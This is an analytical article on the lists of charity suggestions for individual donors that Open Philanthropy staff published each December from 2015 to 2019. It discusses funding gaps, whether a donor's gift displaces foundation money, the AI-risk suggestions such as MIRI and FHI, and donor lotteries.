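# Open Philanthropy Staff's Suggestions for Individual Donors, 2015–2019

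## Why a large foundation published suggestions for small donors

Each December from 2015 to 2019, Holden Karnofsky published a list of organisations that individual donors might consider giving to. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker he co-founded and ran, suggested the organisations. The lists covered criminal justice reform, farm animal welfare, global development, pandemic preparedness and, from 2016, potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). More lists followed after 2019.

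Open Philanthropy began as a joint project of GiveWell and Good Ventures. GiveWell is a charity evaluator that recommends a handful of "top charities", mostly in global health, to the general public. Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a married couple who aim to give away most of their fortune in their lifetimes. Open Philanthropy's staff looked for promising grants across many causes, and Good Ventures paid for most of them. The organisation was growing fast when the lists began. Karnofsky reported in *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* that it recommended over $100 million in grants in 2016, up from under $20 million in 2015. Open Philanthropy has been called Coefficient Giving since November 2025.

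With that much money available, it is not obvious why anything worth funding was left for someone with $500 to give. Staff gave several answers over the years, and they do not all have the same consequences for the donor.

### How a list came together

Open Philanthropy looked for giving opportunities with large institutional donors in mind, while GiveWell's top charities were meant for individuals. But some individuals had asked whether Open Philanthropy's work had turned up anything they might support, so Karnofsky polled the team. Open Philanthropy published the answers on 23 December 2015 as *Suggestions for Individual Donors from Open Philanthropy Project Staff*. In this first list, five staff members suggested eight organisations. Staff chose whether to contribute, as they did in later years. As late as May 2018, Karnofsky (2018) described guiding other people's giving as a long-run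 ambition and wrote that outreach to donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz was not yet a major priority.

Every entry in 2015 followed a template in which the staff member explained what the organisation was, why it deserved support, why Open Philanthropy had not fully funded it, whether a longer writeup was coming, and how to donate. The heading "Why we haven't fully funded it" is unusual because people who recommend charities seldom have to explain why they haven't fully funded them themselves.

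Karnofsky cautioned that an organisation on a list was a reasonably strong option within its cause, but not necessarily what the person suggesting it considered the best use of money overall. Alexander Berger suggested two policy groups in 2015, but he and Karnofsky both gave to GiveWell's top charities that year. The explanations were short and informal, and Open Philanthropy had not yet published a full case for any of the eight suggestions. Karnofsky therefore wrote that readers should put weight on a suggestion only if they trusted the judgement of the person who made it.

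Berger made the case for Fed Up, a campaign for looser US monetary policy, in three brief points and conceded that it was a riskier bet than the vast majority of Open Philanthropy's grants. In a comment on the GiveWell blog's copy of the list, *Suggestions for individual donors from Open Philanthropy Project staff*, a reader named Jamie Cassidy called the campaign poorly thought out and "dangerously populist", and Berger's entry did not contain enough information to settle the disagreement.

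Daniel Dewey, who worked full-time on AI grants, added a further warning to Open Philanthropy's 2017 list, advising donors to read other people's arguments and investigate for themselves. Dewey spent most working hours on how a large funder could reduce risks from AI, and thought that how an individual could do so was a very different question.

### Why some gaps stayed open

Open Philanthropy's normal practice often left its staff with nothing to suggest to other donors. A funding gap is the difference between what an organisation could use well and what it expects to receive. When staff found a gap they wanted to fill, they often recommended a single grant for the whole amount. The lists therefore consisted of organisations that staff liked, that could use extra donations of fairly arbitrary size, and whose gaps Open Philanthropy had for some reason not closed. They were not rankings, since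 the foundation might already have fully funded its favourites.

The simplest reason for a funding gap was that Open Philanthropy had limited its own spending. In 2015 the Alliance for Safety and Justice, a new group that aimed to cut incarceration in US states, wanted to raise more than $10 million for the coming year. Chloe Cockburn, who led the work on criminal justice, recommended $1.75 million from Open Philanthropy alongside a personal gift of $250,000 from Tuna. Cockburn would have recommended $5 million if Open Philanthropy had not been limiting its spending in a field it was still learning about. Even then, Cockburn would have left room for other donors, because Cockburn thought a dollar from an individual probably helped the group more than another dollar from the foundation. The Alliance came to depend on the foundation anyway. By Karnofsky's figures, Open Philanthropy's grant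 made up 54 per cent of the group's income in 2016.

Berger saw no obvious point at which more money would stop being useful to the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank that studies how rich countries' policies affect the world's poor, but he did not want it to become reliant on Open Philanthropy. He planned to recommend $1 million a year for three years and admitted that the figure was a bit arbitrary. The think tank had said that it would ideally take at most $2 million a year in unrestricted money from any one source, and its largest unrestricted funder gave $1.2 million.

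By 2016 this worry had led to a rough limit on Open Philanthropy's share of an organisation's funding. In that year's list, Nick Beckstead, a programme officer, suggested the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours and noted that Open Philanthropy would not in any case want to provide more than half of the charity's funding. A blog post of March 2017 explained that an organisation's finances become "fragile" once the share passes 50 per cent. *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from advanced AI, quotes this reasoning. Open Philanthropy sometimes exceeded the limit. In 2017 it provided about 75 per cent of the budget of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a biosecurity think tank. In 2018, according to Open Philanthropy's list, it provided more than half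 of the budget of the National Council for Incarcerated and Formerly Incarcerated Women and Girls. In both cases staff gave the large share as the reason for inviting other donors to contribute.

For Compassion in World Farming USA, which presses companies to treat chickens better, the limit on the foundation's funding was partly legal. A two-year grant of $550,000 in April 2016 already covered roughly half of the group's budget. Lewis Bollard, who led the work on farm animals, cited the public support test, a US tax rule that requires a public charity to get a large enough share of its money from a broad range of donors. Small gifts from individual donors help a charity pass the test in a way that a bigger grant from a dominant funder does not.

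The staff sometimes disagreed about how large grants should be. Beckstead tended to favour larger grants than colleagues did for MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, and the organisations of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Beckstead said this internal debate was a large part of the reason such groups had funding gaps, so donors who followed Beckstead's advice were taking a side in it.

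Some gaps also existed because staff had not looked into them. In 2015, they had not taken the time to find out how the Ploughshares Fund, which works on nuclear weapons, or the Center for Health Security (then at the University of Pittsburgh's medical centre) would use more money.

Claire Zabel gave the fullest explanation in Open Philanthropy's 2019 list, speaking for a committee that handled grants to six organisations, including MIRI and 80,000 Hours. These organisations could raise money elsewhere because other donors were able to judge them. If they depended heavily on Open Philanthropy, its opinion would carry more weight than the time spent forming it could justify, and it would find it hard to stop funding them. Its interest might also put off other donors, which would be a loss because several funders would each notice different things about an organisation. Zabel added that the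 organisations were growing quickly, and that paying for all of that growth would leave less money for other work on the long-term future. The committee had no fixed rule. It could accept providing the overwhelming majority of an organisation's funding if it was very confident in the organisation or in its own ability to withdraw, if the organisation was young and the sum small, or if no other realistic source of money existed.

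A donor needs to know which of these reasons applies. If a programme budget has kept a grant small, an outside gift should add to it. If the foundation limits its grant to a share of the recipient's total income, an outside gift is better still, because it may allow the foundation to give more. The worrying case is a gap nobody has investigated, because the foundation may fund it next year anyway.

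### The displacement objection

GiveWell had already described the underlying problem in *Donor coordination and the "giver's dilemma"*, in which two donors, Alice and Bob, are each willing to close the same charity's funding gap. If either learns that the other will pay, they have reason to give nothing. The objection to the lists is that a billionaire's foundation may respond in a similar way. If an individual's gift leads the foundation to give less than it otherwise would, the charity gains less than the amount of the gift and the foundation keeps the difference.

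A month before the first list, Karnofsky had compared Good Ventures' options in GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015). Good Ventures could wait until individuals had given and then fill the remaining gaps, which the post called "funging". That would fund the charities fully, but individuals who understood the arrangement would have no reason to give. Good Ventures could also match each dollar from individuals, but that would let them decide how much it spent and where. Or it could work out a fair share of each gap and pay that share regardless of what others did. Karnofsky chose this last policy, "splitting", for GiveWell's top charities. Under the rule, Good Ventures would give the larger of two amounts: the total of all the gaps it considered essential ($24.9 million), or half the total of all the gaps that were both worth funding and suited to individuals (about $44.4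 million).

Good Ventures stopped using the formula for the top charities after a year. But Karnofsky (2016), in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, still favoured splitting as the default in hard cases, because he feared that other donors would otherwise learn to avoid any cause that Open Philanthropy entered. The economist S. Nageeb Ali had never encountered splitting before GiveWell described it. In conversation notes published by Open Philanthropy (2016), he judged it defensible, partly because it coordinates many donors without anyone having to talk to each of them.

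Ben Hoffman (2017) objected in *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* that a foundation with around ten billion dollars to give should fund what it believes in. If it must pay only a fair share, he argued, its size relative to other donors suggested a share of more than 80 per cent, not 50. He also thought partial funding was misleading, because a donor who sees a half-funded charity will infer both that Good Ventures counts it among the best uses of its money and that money is short. Hoffman thought it very unlikely that both were true.

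Karnofsky replied at length in the comments that splitting was an attempt to reach the deal Good Ventures would have made with thousands of individual donors if a friendly negotiation with them had been possible. He thought individual giving would probably grow over time, but would grow less if Good Ventures always paid in full. The 50 per cent figure was deliberately and visibly arbitrary, so that nobody would suspect Good Ventures of basing it on the donations it expected. He answered the charge of deception by saying that Open Philanthropy had been open about its refusal to pay more, and that ordinary donors were close to the truth in believing that their gifts provided bednets that otherwise would not arrive.

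In *How should large donors coordinate with small donors*, Wei Dai later complained that charities the foundation favoured but only half funded were absorbing money that individuals might have given to newer and riskier groups. Wei Dai suggested that small donors could act as the foundation's scouts if it paid 80 or 100 per cent and promised early warning before it withdrew. One respondent doubted the premise, since new charities could already apply to several grant programmes.

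Most of this argument concerns what the foundation ought to do. For a donor facing an existing gap, Karnofsky's answer is sound only within a single year. Suppose that a charity's gap carries over from year to year, and that each December a foundation pays half of whatever gap it finds. A donor gives $1,000 just after the foundation has paid. The next December the gap is $1,000 smaller, so the foundation pays $500 less. The December after that, it pays $250 less, leaving the charity only $250 better off for the gift. The foundation offsets less of the gift when opportunities expire, such as when a researcher the charity could not afford takes another job.

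The Center for Health Security is the awkward case. Howie Lempel suggested it in December 2015, before staff had investigated it, and during 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended $16 million for it. Gifts from the first list's readers may have paid for some useful work in the months between, but it is hard to believe that they mattered much after that.

### Testing the objection on MIRI

MIRI's case can be examined more closely because it and Open Philanthropy both published their figures. According to Open Philanthropy's page for its 2016 grant, MIRI had a budget of about $2 million a year and $2.4 million to $2.6 million in reserve. It expected $1.6 million to $2 million in income for 2016 before any money from Open Philanthropy. A grant of $1.5 million a year for two years would have closed much of its funding gap and let it hire four to six more researchers. Open Philanthropy's staff doubted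 the value of MIRI's research but saw other merits in the organisation, and felt they could defend any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year. They chose $500,000 for one year because they thought it would most accurately signal their attitude.

So MIRI could still use roughly $1 million more a year, and Open Philanthropy left that gap because of doubt and signalling, not because it lacked money. MIRI (2016) announced the grant in September and noted that its growth plans assumed continued support from other donors. In the list of 14 December 2016, Dewey wrote that Open Philanthropy would probably give the same amount in 2017 and then either raise or lower it the following year.

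Open Philanthropy raised its support for MIRI early. In October 2017, it recommended $3.75 million over three years (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, 2017). That is $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the earlier rate and an increase of $750,000 a year. Somebody who had sent MIRI $1,000 ten months before, in December 2016, might well have felt foolish on seeing the increase.

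Yet Open Philanthropy's published reasons for increasing its support for MIRI did not depend on what individuals had given. An outstanding machine-learning researcher had reviewed one of MIRI's results very positively, and Open Philanthropy had by then made enough other AI grants that a large one to MIRI would no longer look like an outsized endorsement. MIRI conservatively estimated that it could usefully spend an average of $2.5 million a year in 2018–2020, and Open Philanthropy offered half. MIRI also reported that the increase was conditional on its raising the other half elsewhere. Open Philanthropy was willing to consider giving more if MIRI could spend it well and found enough outside support to keep the foundation's share at or below 50 per cent. On those terms, outside funding increases the foundation's giving rather than displacing it.

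This was not really a match, though. MIRI already expected at least $1.6 million a year from other donors, well over the $1.25 million it had to raise, so one more gift of $1,000 would not have decided whether it met the condition. Such a gift could have brought in foundation money only if MIRI had wanted to grow well past its conservative estimate.

A gift made in December 2016 probably increased MIRI's total funding by about the amount given. Open Philanthropy's contribution for the year was already fixed, and Beckstead reported that MIRI was holding off on trial hires of at least a couple of promising researchers for lack of funds. If MIRI spent the gift in 2017, it paid for something that the later grant could not fund retroactively. If MIRI kept it in reserve until 2018, the gift still added to the total, but MIRI was much better funded by then and its need for another dollar was probably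 less urgent. These conclusions rely on what Open Philanthropy and MIRI chose to publish, and nobody can observe what Open Philanthropy would have offered if individual donors had stopped giving to MIRI.

Staff acknowledged that such questions were hard. When Dewey suggested FHI again in 2017, it had already received a grant of $1,995,425, and another large one was under review. He thought it reasonable to ask whether individuals' money would still make a difference there, and could not answer with confidence. In 2018 Luke Muehlhauser wrote that several of the best opportunities from earlier years had less room for funding, partly because Open Philanthropy had since funded them. Donors could not easily predict Open Philanthropy's grants either. In 2019 it gave MIRI $2,652,500 over two years on top of the 2017 money, and based the amount on its committee's pooled judgements.

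### Later changes to the entries

Five lists used the template, with small adjustments. In 2016 Karnofsky acknowledged that staff often picked a grant size "non-systematically and somewhat arbitrarily" when a wide range was defensible. He promised more work on the principles.

In the 2019 list, Karnofsky added that the suggestions came from individual programme officers or teams and did not necessarily represent Karnofsky's own view or the institution's considered one. Karnofsky also added that Open Philanthropy would no longer publish every potentially relevant relationship between its staff and the organisations on the list. The copy on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Open Philanthropy staff suggestions for individual donors*, attributed this change to a policy. In earlier entries, Bollard had disclosed friendships with the leaders of a campaign at the Humane Society of the United States,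 and Beckstead had disclosed a seat on the board of the charity that housed 80,000 Hours. The 2019 list still included some disclosures, such as the note that Persis Eskander had co-founded the Wild Animal Initiative. But Karnofsky still asked readers to rely on their trust in the person making the suggestion, although they now had less information on which to base that trust.

Open Philanthropy's November 2020 list dropped the entries on why it had not fully funded an organisation. Karnofsky explained in the list that most of the grants came out of limited budgets for each focus area. The caveats changed too. Many organisations were now included because they suited individual donors or because the recommender thought they would appeal to readers, and Karnofsky warned against treating the list as Open Philanthropy's strongest grantees. A limited budget is the most reassuring of the old reasons,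 since it suggests that a gift will add to the foundation's money. But Karnofsky gave this reason only for most cases, and readers could no longer tell which organisations were the exceptions.

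## What staff suggested each year, and why

Staff chose whether to contribute to the lists, and only Chloe Cockburn, on criminal justice, and Lewis Bollard, on farm animals, wrote entries in all five years. An organisation could drop off the list because the person who knew it best did not write that December, so its absence is weak evidence that staff thought less of it. The dates below come from Open Philanthropy's own index, *Blog Posts*.

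| Date | AI suggestions | Suggestions in other causes |
|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2015 | None | Criminal justice: Alliance for Safety and Justice, Bronx Freedom Fund (Chloe Cockburn). Farm animals: The Humane League, Humane Society of the United States' Farm Animal Protection campaign (Lewis Bollard). Other policy: Center for Global Development, Fed Up (Alexander Berger). Nuclear weapons: Ploughshares Fund (Nick Beckstead). Biosecurity: Center for Health Security (Howie Lempel) |
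| 14 December 2016 | MIRI, FHI (Daniel Dewey and Beckstead) | Biosecurity: Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense (Jaime Yassif). Criminal justice: Alliance for Safety and Justice, Cosecha (Cockburn). Farm animals: Animal Charity Evaluators, Compassion in World Farming USA (Bollard). Effective altruism: 80,000 Hours, Centre for Effective Altruism (Beckstead). Nuclear weapons: Ploughshares Fund (Beckstead). Any cause: a fund Beckstead helped to run, a donor lottery (Beckstead) |
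| 22 December 2017 | Long-Term Future Fund, academic safety research through a donor lottery, FHI, Center for Human-Compatible AI, MIRI (Dewey); FHI or MIRI (Beckstead) | Biosecurity: Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, Center for Health Security (Yassif). Criminal justice: Good Call, Court Watch NOLA (Cockburn). Farm and wild animals: Compassion in World Farming USA, Wild-Animal Suffering Research (Bollard). Effective altruism: Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours, EA Community Fund (Beckstead). Nuclear weapons: ALLFED (Beckstead). Any cause: Long-Term Future Fund, a donor lottery (Beckstead) |
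| 20 December 2018 | No named organisation | Criminal justice: National Council for Incarcerated and Formerly Incarcerated Women and Girls, Texas Organizing Project (Cockburn). Farm animals: EA Animal Welfare Fund, The Humane League (Bollard, Amanda Hungerford). Other policy: Center for Global Development, International Refugee Assistance Project (Berger). Any cause: small one-off gifts, Effective Altruism Funds, a donor lottery (Luke Muehlhauser) |
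| 18 December 2019 | MIRI, Ought (Claire Zabel, for a committee) | Criminal justice: the National Council, Life Comes From It, Worth Rises (Cockburn, Jesse Rothman, Michelle Crentsil). Farm and wild animals: Wild Animal Initiative, Sinergia Animal (Hungerford, Bollard, Persis Eskander). Other policy: Center for Global Development, International Refugee Assistance Project, California YIMBY (Berger). Science: Engineers Without Borders (Chris Somerville, Heather Youngs). Long-term future: 80,000 Hours, Centre for Effective Altruism, FHI, Global Priorities Institute (Zabel, for the committee). Any cause: as in 2018 (Zabel) |

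Berger suggested the Center for Global Development in all three years he contributed. In 2015 he credited it with a part in decisions about billions of dollars for the world's poor, but by 2018 he said he had no clear sense of what an extra donation would do. Bollard suggested The Humane League, which campaigns against factory farming, in 2015 and 2018. He first called it a lean organisation and a good bet for a small donor. By the 2018 list it had a new $10 million grant, and Bollard and Hungerford gave it more credit than any other group for over 1,000 corporate pledges on animal welfare. Cockburn's choices changed most. Of the nine criminal justice groups Cockburn suggested over five years, only the Alliance for Safety and Justice and the National Council appeared twice. Some of the others appealed because a donor could see what a gift did. The Bronx Freedom Fund posted bail for people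 who could not afford it, and kept about 150 people a year out of jail with roughly $90,000 in use at a time. Courts return bail when defendants appear, as 97 per cent of the fund's clients did, so the same dollar could help several people. Even so, Cockburn would have picked the Alliance over the bail fund.

### No AI suggestion in 2015

Open Philanthropy's first list, in 2015, included no AI suggestions, although Beckstead noted in it that the organisation gave AI risk and pandemics a higher priority than nuclear weapons. His only suggestion was the Ploughshares Fund, which works on nuclear weapons. He thought that the field neglected advocacy compared with policy analysis. Ploughshares was the field's largest funder focused on advocacy, it wanted more money, and its leaders had been helpful when staff were surveying the field. Beckstead also said that he had only a limited understanding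 of the organisations involved.

Nobody explained why the list had no AI entry. The reason may be that Open Philanthropy's AI programme was still young. It did not publish Karnofsky's two posts on its views about advanced AI and the opportunity for philanthropy until 6 May 2016. But staff included Ploughshares even though they had not looked closely at it either.

### MIRI and FHI in 2016

Dewey began the AI section of Open Philanthropy's 2016 list with MIRI, although he and his colleagues had strong reservations about MIRI's past research on Agent Foundations, a mathematical programme on how an ideal agent would reason and make decisions. Staff thought MIRI had made fairly limited progress, and that the programme could do less to reduce risks from AI than other research they would consider funding. They held the second view tentatively, because some of their advisers thought versions of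 the programme could have significant value if researchers pursued them well.

Dewey took most of his reasons for suggesting MIRI anyway from Open Philanthropy's page on its grant, and ranked them by importance. The first was that MIRI was "shovel-ready", meaning that it worked specifically on risks from advanced AI and could use more money at once. Staff knew of very few organisations like that. The second was intellectual diversity. MIRI thought catastrophic accidents unusually likely and was pessimistic about general safety measures, and staff wanted some people in the field to concentrate on how standard approaches could go wrong. The third was that staff might have misjudged the research, in which case supporting it could be very valuable because traditional funders were unlikely to do so. Dewey gave less weight to MIRI's past good effects outside its technical work, which staff would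 have found hard to predict, and to the possibility that its research would improve now that some of its researchers had turned to machine learning.

He added that, in his view, no other organisation was so fully focused on global catastrophic risks from advanced AI. He also thought MIRI was unusually good at concentrating on whatever it believed would be most effective, and valued this even though he disagreed with its judgement. Because the area was so uncertain, he wanted individual donors to make up their own minds and not treat Open Philanthropy's grant as decisive evidence.

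Dewey's case for MIRI rests mostly on the scarcity of organisations devoted to AI risk and on the possibility that staff were wrong, not on MIRI having produced good research. The case would therefore weaken as other such organisations became ready to take donations. In 2016 the field was small enough for a donor to share Dewey's doubts and still accept his suggestion. His praise for MIRI's focus is less useful to a donor, because a group that focuses on the wrong thing does little good.

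Dewey expressed no such reservations about FHI. He called *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book that Bostrom wrote with help from FHI's staff, the best existing analysis of how people might lose control of very powerful AI systems. The book had also brought attention, money and legitimacy to the subject. FHI also had links with mainstream AI research. FHI's Stuart Armstrong had worked with Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind, FHI had hired Owain Evans for his expertise in machine learning, and Jan Leike had moved from FHI to DeepMind. Dewey found it very promising to give good researchers a place to work on AI risk, especially if they then went on to prominent laboratories. Individual donors could also pay for personal assistants, outside contractors or people with fewer formal qualifications. Academic grants rarely cover these, and FHI had little unrestricted money.

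Beckstead largely agreed with Dewey about MIRI, but his additional reasons relied more on other people's opinions. Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman, whom he trusted greatly on this topic, had argued to him that Open Philanthropy's grant should have been larger. He noted that both had some connection to MIRI. Other people he trusted were very unenthusiastic about MIRI's work, and he expected them to say less in public, so a donor who followed only the public discussion would get too favourable a picture. Beckstead still gave a lot of weight to the support of a couple of well-informed people, because he wanted funders to back a variety of approaches.

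Beckstead's last reason was that his own views on AI risk had moved towards those of Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and he would not have been very surprised if they moved further. He saw giving to MIRI as an appropriate response to a change of mind he might yet have. This argument is weak, because someone who can predict which way new evidence will move their views should already have moved them. It is stronger if the donation is treated as insurance, because if Beckstead later came to agree with Yudkowsky, he would be glad that MIRI had been able to hire in the meantime.

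Beckstead also ranked his choices, after giving some general advice about who should make the decision. His top tier was MIRI, FHI, 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports the effective altruism community. Within that tier, he put AI ahead of community building, MIRI ahead of FHI because MIRI's funding gap looked larger, and 80,000 Hours ahead of CEA. He did not hold these preferences strongly, partly because he was unsure how much Open Philanthropy would give to each.

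The case for 80,000 Hours was the most quantitative. The charity counted the people who changed their career plans because of its advice and weighted each change by its likely impact, and the monthly total was tripling every year. Beckstead had looked into some of these changes a couple of years earlier and thought them meaningful. But he had conflicts of interest, which he disclosed. He sat on the board of CEA, which 80,000 Hours was part of, and had once worked at FHI. Those ties covered three of his four choices, all except his favourite, MIRI.

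### Five AI options in 2017

A year later the AI section of Open Philanthropy's list had five options, which Dewey did not rank. He opened with his warning that a foundation and an individual face very different questions, and he accounted for the difference in his first two options, which pooled small gifts. One was the Long-Term Future Fund, which Beckstead managed and to which Dewey gave the part of his own donations meant for the long-term future. The other, Shulman's idea, was for the winner of a donor lottery to fund academic research on AI safety. Dewey thought that small donors would generally struggle to make effective grants to academics, but that a lottery winner would have enough money to make the effort worthwhile. The winner could also ask him how to add to existing projects at places such as Stanford or MILA, an AI institute in Montreal.

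Dewey suggested FHI for a new reason. He now thought it had the best chance of any organisation of producing researchers on AI strategy and governance, who study how governments, companies and others should handle the technology. He had no detailed account of how an extra donation would help produce them. FHI's activities changed a lot from year to year, and most of its expected benefit lay in indirect effects on the long-term future. Still, it seemed reasonable to him to expect that more money would help FHI do more and better work. That would be reasonable to expect of almost any competent research group, so this part of the case depends heavily on Dewey's high opinion of FHI.

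The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a research centre based mainly at the University of California, Berkeley. Dewey noted that NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted CHAI's paper *Inverse Reward Design* for an oral presentation, and he knew of no AI safety paper that mainstream academics had received better. The paper is about AI systems that treat the goal their designers wrote down as evidence of what the designers wanted, rather than following it to the letter. CHAI's researchers also reported that many applicants to Berkeley's doctoral programme in AI mentioned safety as a possible research interest. Both points support Dewey's claim that CHAI was helping the field to grow, though an outsider could check the first, while the second came from CHAI itself. Neither shows whether the research would make powerful AI systems safer.

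MIRI had the longer of the two AI entries in 2016 but now got a single line, which referred readers to that year's arguments and to the page for its latest grant. That grant was much larger than the one before, so the short entry hardly suggests lost interest.

In 2017, Beckstead put FHI and MIRI in his first tier and CEA, 80,000 Hours and the EA Community Fund, which he managed, in his second. He described this as a new and tentative preference for work directly on AI safety over work that promotes effective altruism. The change was modest, since he had already listed AI first within his top tier in 2016 and considered the second tier in 2017 "not far behind".

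He was not fully sure what had changed his mind. He was more impressed than before with the records of MIRI and FHI, including their ability to bring in talented people, and some of his friends had reached similar conclusions. He also thought that money had become a less important bottleneck for AI safety, so the effective altruism community's ability to recruit new donors mattered less. This last reason also weakens the case for giving to MIRI or FHI, because a donation does less good if AI safety is less short of money.

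Funding also explains why Beckstead no longer favoured MIRI over FHI. He now saw less difference in how much more money each could use, and had little opinion about which was better. Open Philanthropy's recent grant to MIRI probably accounts for much of this change, although Beckstead did not mention it. He did not say that he thought less of MIRI's research, and if anything his opinion of the organisation had risen.

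For people who doubted that anyone could foresee advanced AI well enough to prepare for it, Beckstead suggested one of Yassif's biosecurity groups or ALLFED, David Denkenberger's project on how to feed people after a global catastrophe. ALLFED replaced Ploughshares as his choice on nuclear weapons, partly because of some rough calculations. His preference for biosecurity over nuclear weapons had also weakened, because a spreadsheet by his colleague Claire Zabel had led him to lower his estimate of the chance of a global catastrophe from biological weapons. He offered all of this more tentatively than his AI suggestions.

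### From no organisation to a committee's six

Neither Dewey nor Beckstead contributed in 2018. Luke Muehlhauser wrote the parts of Open Philanthropy's list on effective altruism, institutional decision-making, and the safety and strategy of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. He named no organisation in any of these areas because the best earlier opportunities had less room for funding. Instead, he described how he gave his own money.

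Muehlhauser was confident that better opportunities for individual donors existed, but he mostly lacked the time to find and vet them. He hoped that the supply of trained grant investigators would begin to catch up with the supply of money. Dewey's difficulty in 2016 had been that very few organisations were ready to use a donation, whereas Muehlhauser's in 2018 was that too few people had the time and training to judge the opportunities.

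Open Philanthropy's 2019 list again named specific organisations. Zabel wrote on behalf of the Committee for Effective Altruism Support, whose other members saw the text before publication. The committee dealt with groups whose work was unusually intangible or hard to assess, and Zabel listed six of them: 80,000 Hours, CEA, FHI, the Global Priorities Institute, MIRI and Ought. The Global Priorities Institute does research in philosophy and economics at Oxford on how to do the most good. Ought was a nonprofit that studied how machine learning could help people reason about hard questions.

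Zabel considered 80,000 Hours, CEA and FHI reasonable choices for any donor who found effective altruism focused on the long-term future compelling. Zabel thought the services of 80,000 Hours and CEA were mostly of fairly high quality or improving. FHI's activities varied so much in expected value that Zabel vouched only for their average.

To choose MIRI or Ought, a donor probably also had to find the case for work on risks from transformative AI plausible and think that the organisation's specific approach was worth supporting. Zabel called the two organisations "fairly compelling" for anyone who accepted both premises. But donors would mostly want help with judging the approach. In 2016 Dewey had doubted MIRI's approach and offered other reasons to support MIRI. Three years later the committee gave none of those reasons and left donors to judge the approach themselves, which few of them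 were equipped to do.

After the committee's six organisations, Zabel reprinted Muehlhauser's advice from 2018 and said it was still good. Readers therefore saw the list followed by a statement that several of the best earlier opportunities had less room for funding. The two are compatible, since an organisation can be a reasonable choice without being among the best. But a donor who trusted Zabel in particular had reason to give the statement more weight, because it was Zabel's personal view, whereas the list was an attempt to speak for a group.

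The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning, is not on any of the five lists, although people sometimes associate it with them.

### The lists after 2019

Open Philanthropy's November 2020 list had no AI entry. *Suggestions for Individual Donors From Open Philanthropy Staff* (Berger, 2023) included one, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which helps technical experts move into careers in government and policy. Julian Hazell suggested it and wanted its donor base to grow until Open Philanthropy provided only a minority of its funding. A year later Open Philanthropy (2024) suggested Horizon again, along with the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, the British think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience, and three pooled funds. One of the funds, the Long-Term Future Fund, was the only AI option from the first five lists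 to reappear in the lists of 2020, 2023, 2024 or 2025. On 19 December 2025 Coefficient Giving (2025) named a single AI organisation, Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), which tests how well AI systems complete complex tasks without human help. Peter Favaloro and the technical AI safety team suggested it and noted that it was not a Coefficient Giving grantee, so donors did not have to worry about displacing an existing grant. METR accepts no funding from AI laboratories, to avoid conflicts of interest, but has to compete with them for staff. Coefficient Giving's *Blogs*, an index whose latest dated post is from 22 October 2026, shows no list for 2026.

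## The advice to let someone else decide

In Open Philanthropy's 2016 list, Beckstead put advice about who should decide where to give ahead of any recommended organisation. He advised donors to follow their own choice if they already had one and doubted that more thought or a better-informed delegate would change it. Donors who knew someone likely to choose better than they would should give that person the money. Donors who were unsure both where to give and whom to trust should enter a donor lottery, a pool in which each donor's chance of deciding where all the money goes equals their share of it. They would then need to think carefully only if they won.

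Anyone who wanted Beckstead to choose could give to the EA Giving Group. He was one of its two decision-makers and was sending his own donations there. It was a donor-advised fund, an account held by a public charity. A donor pays money in, takes the tax deduction immediately, and later recommends which charities should get the money. The public charity owns the money and can legally reject a recommendation, though it rarely does.

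Beckstead thought the EA Giving Group might suit people who met some combination of four conditions: they cared about effective altruism or global catastrophic risks, trusted his judgement, could assess the fund's short record, and had little time to choose for themselves. A donor who knows enough to assess such a fund can probably assess some of its grantees too, so for most people the decision depended on whether they trusted Beckstead.

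He repeated the advice in Open Philanthropy's 2017 list but replaced the EA Giving Group with the Long-Term Future Fund, one of four pooled funds that CEA had launched that February as EA Funds. Beckstead managed two of the four and Bollard managed a third. Dewey, who listed the Long-Term Future Fund first among his AI options, argued that money for the long-term future goes further when someone with time and experience gives it in large amounts, talks to the recipients and helps them start or extend projects. He also thought that Beckstead represented his values well, though a donor who didn't know Beckstead could not assume the same.

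Some of their colleagues delegated too. In a post about their donations for 2017, Karnofsky, Berger and colleagues each explained where they were giving. Morgan Davis, the grants manager, put 75 per cent into the Long-Term Future Fund. Davis had considered giving directly to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a new nonprofit that does administrative work for researchers, but compared the impulse to picking stocks when a mutual fund would often do better. Ajeya Cotra called a donor lottery a strong default for small donors. Cotra had already found a promising new project and did not expect winning to change that choice, but entered anyway to form the habit and to support donor lotteries as an institution. Helen Toner knew the founders of the same project and gave them most of that year's donations directly, as Beckstead's first piece of advice would recommend.

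### The arithmetic of a lottery

Carl Shulman proposed donor lotteries in 2016 and ran the first with Paul Christiano. Suppose a donor puts $1,000 into a $100,000 pool. The donor has a 1 per cent chance of allocating the whole pool, so the expected amount they allocate is 0.01 × $100,000 = $1,000, the same as they could have given alone. But choosing well takes much less time per dollar. If the winner spends 50 hours on research, that is half an hour for every $1,000 in the pool. A hundred donors doing the same research separately would spend 5,000 hours.

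What the other entrants would fund also matters little. In this example, the donor's $1,000 has a 99 per cent chance of going to somebody else's choice, an expected loss of $990. The donor also has a 1 per cent chance of directing $99,000 of other people's money, an expected gain of $990 that cancels out the loss. A donor should still worry about entrants who would fund something harmful and would do so more effectively with a larger sum.

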